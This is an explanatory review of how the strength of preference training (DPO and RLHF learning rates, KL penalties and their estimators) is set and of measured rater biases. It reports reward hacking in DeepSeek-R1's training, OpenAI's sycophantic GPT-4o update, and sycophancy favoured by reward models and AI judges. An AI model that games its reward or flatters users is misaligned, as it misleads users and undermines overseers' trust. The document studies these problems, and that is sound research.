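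PPO's clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further in the same direction once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%, from its value when the model sampled the answer. Raising the learning rate then has less effect than the ideal formula predicts. Large training systems also base some updates on answers generated by slightly outdated copies of the model.

The learning rate usually changes during a run. If it rises briefly and then falls steadily to zero, its average is half its peak, and the η in ηn should be that average. A checkpoint saved halfway through such a run differs from the final checkpoint of a run planned to be half as long, because its learning rate has not yet fallen to zero.

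### The best DPO settings depend on the model

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how the learning rate and the KL coefficient β interact. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on about 259,000 preference pairs. They trained every model at learning rates of 1×10⁻⁶, 2×10⁻⁶ and 4×10⁻⁶, combined with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They also tested further settings for individual model sizes, with learning rates from 8×10⁻⁸ to 8×10⁻⁶. Each run went through the data once, in about 2,030 steps.

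They scored the models on four chat benchmarks, where another language model judged the answers, and on seven fixed tests of skills such as mathematics, science and following instructions. The table gives the best learning rate in millionths, with β in parentheses.

| Model size | All benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | Fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 (0.01) | 8 (0.01) | 4 (0.04) |
| 1.7 billion | 8 (0.01) | 4 (0.02) | 8 (0.01) |
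| 4 billion | 2 (0.01) | 0.4 (0.01) | 2 (0.01) |
| 8 billion | 1 (0.01) | 0.4 (0.01) | 4 (0.01) |
| 14 billion | 0.4 (0.01) | 0.4 (0.01) | 4 (0.02) |

Across all benchmarks, the best learning rate rose between the two smallest models, then fell twentyfold as models got larger. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, enough for the best to beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. DPO improved on the starting model by 176 points, but the worst settings made the model worse than it was at the start.

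The best overall β was 0.01 at every size, but this was also the lowest value tested, so the true optimum may be lower. Several of the best learning rates were also at the edge of the range tested. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the small differences between settings may be due to chance.

The DPO loss itself suggests why such small values of β leave so much to the learning rate. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. The gradient for a pair is proportional to

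β × σ(−βh)

Adam largely cancels the constant factor β at the front of the gradient. The remaining factor, σ(−βh), starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 when h reaches 1/β, which is 100 nats at β = 0.01 and 25 nats at β = 0.04. Until h approaches that size, β does little to slow training, and the learning rate and step count mostly determine how far the model moves.

The best settings also depend on what a team wants to improve. At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate for the fixed tests was ten times the best one for chat. Two judge models ranked the settings similarly at every size except the smallest, with correlations of 0.90 or more. But Mahadik and colleagues note that this agreement does not rule out a shared bias, so the settings that scored best on chat could partly reflect that bias.

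### When settings fail to transfer

A common shortcut is to tune a small model and reuse its settings on a larger one. Mahadik and colleagues measured how well this works on a scale from 0 (the best setting on the target model) to 1 (the worst). Among the nine settings they tried on every model, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 was best for both of the smaller models. That setting scored 0.997, almost the worst possible, on the 4-billion-parameter model but 0.29 on the 8-billion one, so closeness in size was a poor guide. Matching sizes across model families didn't help much either, as the rankings for Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B had a correlation of −0.67.

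Changing the preference data could reverse the result. The researchers repeated the nine settings on 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. For the models with 4 billion parameters or more, the best setting now combined the highest learning rate with the highest β. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best setting for each dataset was the worst for the other.

The ideal formula may explain part of this reversal. One pass through UltraFeedback takes about 469 steps, less than a quarter as many as a pass through the original data. For the two largest models, the best learning rate among the nine settings rose from 1 to 4 millionths, so learning rate times step count stayed almost the same, at about 0.002. The match could be a coincidence, because 1 and 4 millionths were the lowest and highest rates in this comparison. The formula also doesn't explain why a higher β worked better. The experiment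 changed the data and the number of steps together, so it can't separate their effects.

The loss on held-out preference pairs was an unreliable way to choose settings. Picking the setting with the lowest loss lowered scores by an average of 0.53 across all benchmarks, and for the smallest model this meant choosing the worst setting for chat. Short trial runs on the target model were more useful. After 600 steps, about 30% of a run, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the setting ranked first at that point also finished best.

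### The same β can give a different penalty

In reinforcement learning, the effect of β also depends on how the software computes the KL penalty. The exact divergence would require a sum over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from the tokens the model samples. Let u be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's probability for it. The two common estimators are

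K1 = −log u

K3 = u − 1 − log u

K1 and K3 both give the correct KL divergence when averaged over the model's own samples, but K3 varies less from sample to sample. A developer can subtract either estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that, of these four combinations, only subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average.

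Adding K1 to the loss produces no penalty on average. Its expected gradient is the average gradient of log p over the model's own samples, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. Changing β therefore changes only the amount of random noise in the updates.

The usual penalty is reverse KL, KL(p ‖ p₀), which averages over the trained model's answers. Adding K3 to the loss, as GRPO does, instead gives a gradient that acts, token by token, like that of forward KL, KL(p₀ ‖ p). Forward KL averages over the reference model's choices and strongly penalizes the trained model if it stops producing outputs that the reference model produces.

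An example with two tokens shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the reference model gives each token a probability of 50%, and training has raised one of them to 90% or 99%. The table gives the average pull back toward the reference model per unit of β, measured as the gradient with respect to the log-odds. It also includes what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained real models.

| Estimator and placement | Pull at 90% | Pull at 99% | Training in practice |
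|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.20 | 0.05 | stable |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | 0.49 | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.20 | −0.44 | partial or complete collapse |

At 90%, K3 in the loss pulls twice as hard as the correct penalty, and at 99% it pulls about eleven times as hard, so no single factor converts β from one implementation to the other. With K3 in the reward, the penalty in this example pushes the model further from the reference.

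The training experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. For Qwen at β = 0.05, putting K1 in the reward beat putting K3 in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science tests. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

With both stable versions, a smaller β gave higher scores. These problems have answers that a program can check, so the reward has few errors for a penalty to guard against. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, three methods for training reasoning, dropped the penalty because they thought it kept the model too close to the reference. Dropping it may not be safe in preference training, where the reward is less reliable.

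A KL penalty can also keep training stable when an older copy of the model generates the samples. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on arithmetic puzzles, training was unstable without a penalty, but a β of only 0.005 stabilized it, with either the K1 estimator in the reward or K3 in the loss. A team that lowers β to learn more from its labels could lose this stability.

### How a KL penalty protects other skills

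Preference training can also damage abilities that the preference data don't cover. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this by training three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, where a reward model scored the answers. The table shows average percentage accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Model size | Before chat training | No KL penalty | Reverse KL | Forward KL | CoKL |
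|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 45.9 | 4.1 | 34.4 | 35.8 | 36.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 58.6 | 35.0 | 41.2 | 52.1 | 52.5 |
| 4 billion | 69.8 | 56.0 | 23.6 | 62.3 | 62.2 |

Without a penalty, the smallest model lost nearly all its mathematical ability, while its chat reward rose from −12.9 to 74.0. With a forward KL penalty, it kept most of that ability, but its chat reward reached only 67.6. The larger models forgot less, and forward KL lowered their chat reward little, if at all.

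This protection came from a KL penalty computed on the model's answers to 512 mathematics problems stored from the first stage. The penalty didn't constrain the model's chat answers. An ordinary KL penalty is computed on the preference prompts, so it restrains mathematical answers only indirectly, through the parameters that the two tasks share. The results therefore show that a KL penalty can protect a skill when it is computed on prompts that use that skill, but they don't show how much protection a penalty on chat alone would give.

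Reverse KL on the 4-billion-parameter model did worse than no penalty. The researchers had chosen the coefficients on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 0.001 for reverse KL and 1 for forward KL, and used them at every size. Reverse KL may have failed partly because its coefficient didn't transfer well to the larger model. The thousandfold gap between the two coefficients is another reason not to compare values of β across kinds of penalty.

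Ordinary penalties preserve the reference model's mistakes along with its skills, and the study proposes CoKL to address this. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the KL-penalized optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e², which raises its probability only to 65%. CoKL instead penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of different correct answers and lets their total probability rise. On the smallest model, it kept about as much mathematical ability as forward KL and reached a chat reward of 74.4, slightly above training with no penalty. CoKL requires a way to check which answers are correct, which is often unavailable for chat.

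Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, found a similar conflict between learning and retention when training a 0.76-billion-parameter model on mathematics. A stronger KL penalty reduced the damage to the model's predictions on text similar to its earlier training data, but the strongest penalty substantially lowered its accuracy on mathematics and the share of problems it could solve in several attempts.

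Mixing a little of the earlier kind of text into the mathematics training worked better than any of the penalties tested. With up to 5% of the training tokens drawn from such text, the model predicted that text better than the starting model did, and its mathematical accuracy stayed about the same. However, the mixture lowered accuracy on coding tests.

If the KL penalty on chat answers is the main protection for the model's other skills, lowering β so that the model learns more from biased preference labels puts those skills at risk. A separate penalty on stored prompts, or a small share of earlier training data, would let a team choose the strength of preference training with less risk to those skills.

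## How do laboratories choose these settings?

Laboratories choose the strength of preference training mostly by trial and error. They train versions of a model at several settings, score them and keep the best. The outcome depends on which settings they try and on who or what does the scoring.

### Choosing by human ratings

For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked people to rate answers from models trained with different KL coefficients (β). Ratings were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

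The researchers used human ratings to choose the learning rate too. They tried values from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ on the models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters, but had enough computing power to try only two values on the 175-billion-parameter model. Every run with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged unless the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the updates.

On the smallest model, training on more than 256,000 sampled answers did not help. In runs twice that long, scores on two reading-comprehension tests started above those of the original GPT-3 and ended slightly below them. Mixing in enough pretraining text reversed such losses, but raising β to 2, 100 times its default value, did not.

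Human ratings, like a gold model, can fail to reveal a bias that the raters share with the people who labeled the training data. OpenAI split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy. The labelers evidently had much in common, possibly including their biases.

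### Olmo 3's sweep

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent recipe in detail. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the models with their training data and code. The Think versions reason at length before answering, while the Instruct versions answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

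The preference labels for DPO came from models, not people. For most prompts, the researchers treated a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answer as preferred and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's answer as rejected. For the Instruct models, they added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

The learning rate and the number of preference pairs varied between runs, while the other settings stayed fixed. Each run went through its data once in batches of 128 pairs, so the number of pairs also determined the number of training steps.

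| | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Peak learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Preference pairs | 150,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Steps | about 1,170 | about 1,560 | about 2,030 |

Learning rate times steps, a rough measure of training strength, was about 20 times as high for the Instruct run as for either Think run, although all three used the same β.

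The sweep showed that performance peaks and then falls, and that the peak depends on the task. Scores on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more pairs either did not help or lowered the scores. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still improving at that point. A team that wants both good chat and good mathematics therefore has to compromise on how long to train.

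Such sweeps take little compute compared with the rest of training. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, trying a full set of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, whereas pretraining took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues say they need repeated experiments because post-training theory cannot yet predict the best settings.

The researchers chose settings using both benchmark scores and what they call a "vibe test", in which they talked to each candidate model and judged its behavior informally. The vibe test mattered most for answer length. In a fifth of the pairs judged by GPT-4.1, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the pairs based on model size had a similar gap. For the Instruct models, the researchers limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data.

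The researchers tried several length limits, kept the best checkpoint for each, and chose among them by weighing performance against length. The limit lowered scores on some mathematics tests, but the shorter answers almost always did better in informal tests. The length-limited model also improved more steadily during reinforcement learning and finished with better scores, so the DPO checkpoint with the highest score was not the best starting point for that stage.

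The choice of benchmark can add its own bias. Ettinger and colleagues write that they don't love the style of models that score highly on AlpacaEval, but that a small laboratory benefits from the attention high scores attract. A team that uses such a benchmark to choose training strength may train longer than its users would want.

### Why a β of 5 is not a strong penalty

Many DPO recipes use a β of about 0.1, so Olmo 3's value of 5 looks like a penalty 50 times stronger. But Olmo 3 uses a length-normalized loss, which divides the log-ratio for each answer by the number of tokens in it:

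loss = −log σ( (β/n₁) log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − (β/n₂) log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)] )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The number to compare with an ordinary β is therefore β/n.

| Answer length | Equivalent ordinary β |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.1 |
| 500 tokens | 0.01 |
| 5,000 tokens | 0.001 |

For a 500-token answer, a β of 5 is equivalent to 0.01, which is a tenth of the usual 0.1 and the value that did best in Mahadik's study of DPO settings. If the chosen and rejected answers differ in length, no single conversion applies to both. With a chosen answer of 800 tokens and a rejected one of 200, the equivalent values are 0.006 and 0.025.

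The Allen Institute had used the same loss and the same β in an earlier recipe, *Tulu 3* (2024), with learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷. The researchers compared this loss, length-normalized DPO, with ordinary DPO and with SimPO, which also averages over tokens but has no reference model. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall.

Other published values vary just as widely. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) used a β of 2.5 for SimPO because performance collapsed with a β of 0.1 and three passes through the data. For ordinary DPO, the paper used values from 0.05 on a dialogue dataset to 0.5 on a summarization dataset.

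### Picking the best of many runs

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, developed the method of pairing a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's that Olmo 3 later used. Their main experiment started from the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and used the same length-normalized loss. For each dataset, they tried four learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, combined with β values of 5 and 10. They also tried four dataset sizes, from 100,000 pairs to the full 264,806, and found that a subset usually worked slightly better than the full set.

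They then repeated the best configuration with five random seeds and kept the best run. That run averaged 63.4 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 before preference training and 63.0 for the official Tülu 3 DPO model. Picking the best seed makes a recipe look better than it usually is. If five runs differ only by chance, the best will score about 1.16 standard deviations above the average.

Geng and colleagues also analyzed a simple classifier to explain how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student, and why the amount of training matters. Each training step moves the student's parameters toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. After an amount of training λ, the parameters are

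θ₀ + λ(θ_c − θ_r)

where θ₀ is the student's starting point, and θ_c and θ_r are the better and worse teachers, scaled to length 1. The difference between the teachers points partly toward the correct answer and partly toward their own errors.

For example, suppose the student is right 70.5% of the time, the better teacher 66.7% and the worse one 50%, and their errors are unrelated. The values in the table come from the formula, with the student also starting at length 1.

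| Amount of training λ | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.5% |
| 0.30 | 72.2% (the peak) |
| 0.82 | 70.5% |
| No limit | 61.5% |

Training helps at first because the useful part of the difference corrects the student's mistakes. As training continues, the teachers' errors build up, and the gain is gone by 2.7 times the best amount of training. Olmo 3's models are far more complicated, but their performance rises and falls in the same pattern.

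The calculation assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. If the difference between the teachers points toward a mistake the student already makes, even the first steps can do harm. Rater bias could cause this problem in a model that already flatters users.

Geng and colleagues also showed how far DPO can exaggerate a small difference in style. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on pairs in which the preferred answer had three bolded sections and the rejected one had two. Training raised the model's average from 5.9 bolded sections per answer to 81.1. In a control run where both answers had three, the average barely changed.

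### Reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty

DeepSeek's recipe for its R1 reasoning model combines a small KL coefficient with a limit on how long preference training lasts. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, they replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not hold the model close to its starting point.

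The second stage lasted 1,700 steps and kept most of these settings. The researchers used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic throughout, but added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps. They found that more steps with preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward, so they relied mainly on limiting these steps to protect against an unreliable reward.

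During this final stage, the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its mathematics and code scores mostly rose only slightly. Even a few hundred steps of preference training can therefore greatly change a model's chat answers. Part of the gain could reflect a preference that AlpacaEval's judge shares with the reward model.

The same company trained a later model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different KL strengths, and that a weak penalty or none at all can work better in mathematics. A single β for all tasks could therefore be too strong for mathematics or too weak for chat. The paper does not give the coefficients.

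DeepSeek also corrected the biased gradient of GRPO's usual K3 penalty by multiplying K3 by the ratio of a token's probability under the current model to its probability when it was sampled. A β from an older GRPO recipe would therefore have a different effect with the corrected penalty.

Other teams have dropped the KL penalty. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0 and trained for 300 steps in its main experiments on arithmetic puzzles, where a program can check the answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) chose checkable tasks to avoid training a reward model whose noise could dominate the updates.

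Olmo 3 also used no KL penalty in reinforcement learning, even though some of its rewards were not checkable. General chat made up about 20% of the prompts for the Think models and 29% for the Instruct models, and a language model scored the answers to those prompts. Ettinger and colleagues say that removing the penalty did not cause over-optimization or instability.

During reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 23.3 to 57.9, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8. There was no matching run with a KL penalty, so it isn't clear whether a penalty would have prevented the fall.

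| Model | KL coefficient β | Learning rate | Amount of training | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.02 by default | chosen by a scan | no gain beyond 256,000 answers (1.3B model) | reward model |
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,700 steps, the last 400 with preference rewards | rules and reward models |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,400 steps | rules and a judge model |
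| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 750 steps | rules and a judge model |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 450 steps | rules and a judge model |

DeepSeek's β of 0.001 is 20 times smaller than InstructGPT's, but its penalty was not necessarily 20 times weaker. The reward scales differ, and Lambert notes that PPO traditionally puts the penalty in the reward rather than in the loss.

### The weight of each reward signal

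Most large training runs combine several rewards, and the weight of each one is another control on strength. If a developer adds two rewards, r₁ and r₂, with weights w₁ and w₂, the solution of the KL-penalized objective becomes

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp([w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y)]/β) / Z

Each reward then has its own tilt, w₁/β or w₂/β. Raising w₂ trains the model harder on the second reward without any change to β, the learning rate or the number of steps.

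The choice of settings can go wrong, as it did with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

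For example, suppose that before training, a model is equally likely to give an accurate answer or a flattering one. The primary reward is 1 point higher for the accurate answer, and user ratings are 1 point higher for the flattering one. The table shows how often the trained model gives the accurate answer.

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on user ratings | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
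| 1 | 0 | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% | 12% |

The weights determine which answer training favors, and β determines how strongly. In the last row, a larger β would limit the damage, but only a change to the rewards or their weights could make the accurate answer more likely than the flattering one.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Those tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training. A preference for agreeable answers could therefore raise both the reward and the test result.

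Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### Do laboratories use estimates of rater bias?

None of these laboratories reports using an estimate of rater bias to set the KL coefficient, the learning rate or the number of steps. When they measure or suspect a bias, they usually change the data. Olmo 3's developers measured the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, then removed pairs with large differences.

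DeepSeek did something similar for R1's helpfulness reward model, which learned from 66,000 pairs labeled by another DeepSeek model. Because a judge can favor whichever answer comes first, the researchers had the labeling model judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order. They averaged the scores and kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset.

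R1's limit of 400 steps with preference rewards comes closest to setting strength according to a flaw in the reward, but the researchers based it on signs of reward hacking in longer training, not on a measured bias. Ettinger and colleagues took answer length into account when choosing among reinforcement learning checkpoints. If average scores were tied, they gave more weight to tests on which longer answers do not earn higher scores. This can affect which training strength is chosen, but it does not use an estimate of the bias to set that strength.

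OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update does not give the weight of the user-feedback reward, the KL coefficient, the learning rate or the number of training steps. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new reward had a large weight or whether strong training amplified the effect of a small weight. The company did publish its scans of the KL coefficient and learning rate for InstructGPT in 2022.

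Developers' technical reports also often give only partial or implicit reasons for their labeling choices, or none at all, according to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: applying the developers' own judgment to new cases, providing evidence about a question, and having some authority to decide how the model should behave. Developers can correct a preference for long answers whenever they disagree with it if raters only apply the developers' judgment, but if raters have authority of their own, the same correction overrules them and needs a separate justification.

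## Which rater biases are known, and how are they measured?

The best-documented rater biases are toward length, list formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user. Estimates of their size vary widely, partly because some researchers report win rates, others regression coefficients, and others the share of verdicts that change. A team has to convert such an estimate to the scale of the reward before using it to choose training settings.

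### From a win rate to a reward gap

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers in which only one answer has some feature, such as flattery. If they choose that answer 60% of the time, the odds in its favor are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the log-odds are log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the feature therefore adds 0.41 to an answer's reward.

| Win rate | Log-odds, or reward gap |
|---|---|
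| 51% | 0.04 |
| 53% | 0.12 |
| 56% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |

Win rates usually vary from pair to pair, so averaging their log-odds can give a different result from taking the log-odds of the average win rate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines the bias on a prompt as the average log-odds of preferring an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward between the two kinds of answer.

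For example, suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. Its average win rate is 54%, which suggests a bias of +0.16 in log-odds. But the average of the ten log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model would slightly favor correction. A few agreeing answers that raters strongly reject can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

If the model fits only approximately, Shapira and colleagues prove that

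reward gap ≥ bias − ε/[δ(1 − δ)]

where ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.41 guarantees a gap of at least 0.18.

### Agreement with the user

The standard early measurement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, who used regression. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Each comparison became a number φ, equal to +1, 0 or −1. They then fitted

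P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each coefficient α is the amount one feature adds to the log-odds that raters prefer a response when the other 22 features stay the same. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. A single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by up to about 6 percentage points, or roughly 0.24 in log-odds. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favored truthful answers.

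This regression doesn't show whether the user's beliefs were correct, and agreeing with a correct claim isn't a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to judge the validity of each user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. The paper applies this grader to HH-RLHF, to votes by users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries. The last column of the table leaves out ties and converts the remaining choices to log-odds.

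| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equally | Less | Gap (points) | Log-odds without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 0.10 |

Much of this preference for agreement is harmless. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is a mistake, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Higher stakes roughly doubled the overall gap in Chatbot Arena but nearly removed it in HH-RLHF. An estimate from one group of raters therefore does not reliably predict another group's bias.

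This pattern fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters may favor agreement because they share the user's misconception. That is most likely when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Chatbot Arena's voters do both, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

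Another method compares raters' choices with known facts. For each of 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a persuasive answer that endorsed it and another that corrected and explained it. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the false answer 45% of the time.

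That preference model also chose the false answer over an unexplained correction 95% of the time. This figure reflects both a preference for agreement and a preference for detail, so it can't be used to estimate either one alone.

### Length

Matched pairs address this problem by changing one feature at a time. To vary length, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite an answer to make it longer, then shorten the result. Because the model wrote both the long and short versions, its other habits should largely cancel out. They made 100 pairs for each of five features and had three people judge every pair.

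Reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, a log-odds of 0.41. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

In ordinary preference data, longer answers may also contain more useful information. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized fine-tuning, found that each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of a user preferring an answer by 1.57 on one measure and 1.15 on another. By contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. This small difference doesn't rule out a strong preference for length, because it could also arise if the paired answers were similar in length.

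Length can also inflate estimates of other biases. In *PRISM-X*, a one-point increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds of preference by 1.15 on one measure and 1.31 on the other. Controlling for length reduced these odds ratios to 1.10 and 1.18, so length accounted for about 32% and 39% of the apparent effects in log-odds.

Length and sycophancy are also hard to separate when the judges are AI models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.18 between an answer's length and its sycophancy score, and 0.55 among prompts that appealed to authority. The judges may have reacted to length itself, or longer answers may have contained more flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be entangled with length. A team that measures each bias separately and adds up the results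 may count the same preference twice.

### Formatting

Raters favor lists more strongly than technical jargon. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer had list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. This corresponds to a log-odds of 0.64, compared with 0.18 for jargon. In the matched pairs, reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and human majorities chose it about as often.

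With 100 matched pairs, the figures for human raters have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Taking the majority of three votes exaggerates any preference the raters share.

### Confident tone and AI judges

Much of the recent evidence on confident tone concerns AI judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. The researchers rewrote the worse answer to sound more certain and the better one to sound less certain, and kept only the pairs in which a stronger model still ranked the better answer first. They counted how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong, and repeated the test for other features.

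| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Agreement or flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 39.7% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 13.7% |

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more robust. Some of the verdict changes are also ordinary inconsistency rather than bias. Across all 12 biases tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 and 118 respectively, which is a much clearer sign of bias.

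A flip rate can't be converted directly to log-odds, because a verdict changes only when the bias outweighs the difference in quality. Reward model scores are more informative. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the rewriting reduced the better answer's average reward lead from 4.36 to 4.01, or by about 0.35.

Teams can't simply replace human raters with AI judges to estimate bias. In matched pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, three AI judges preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

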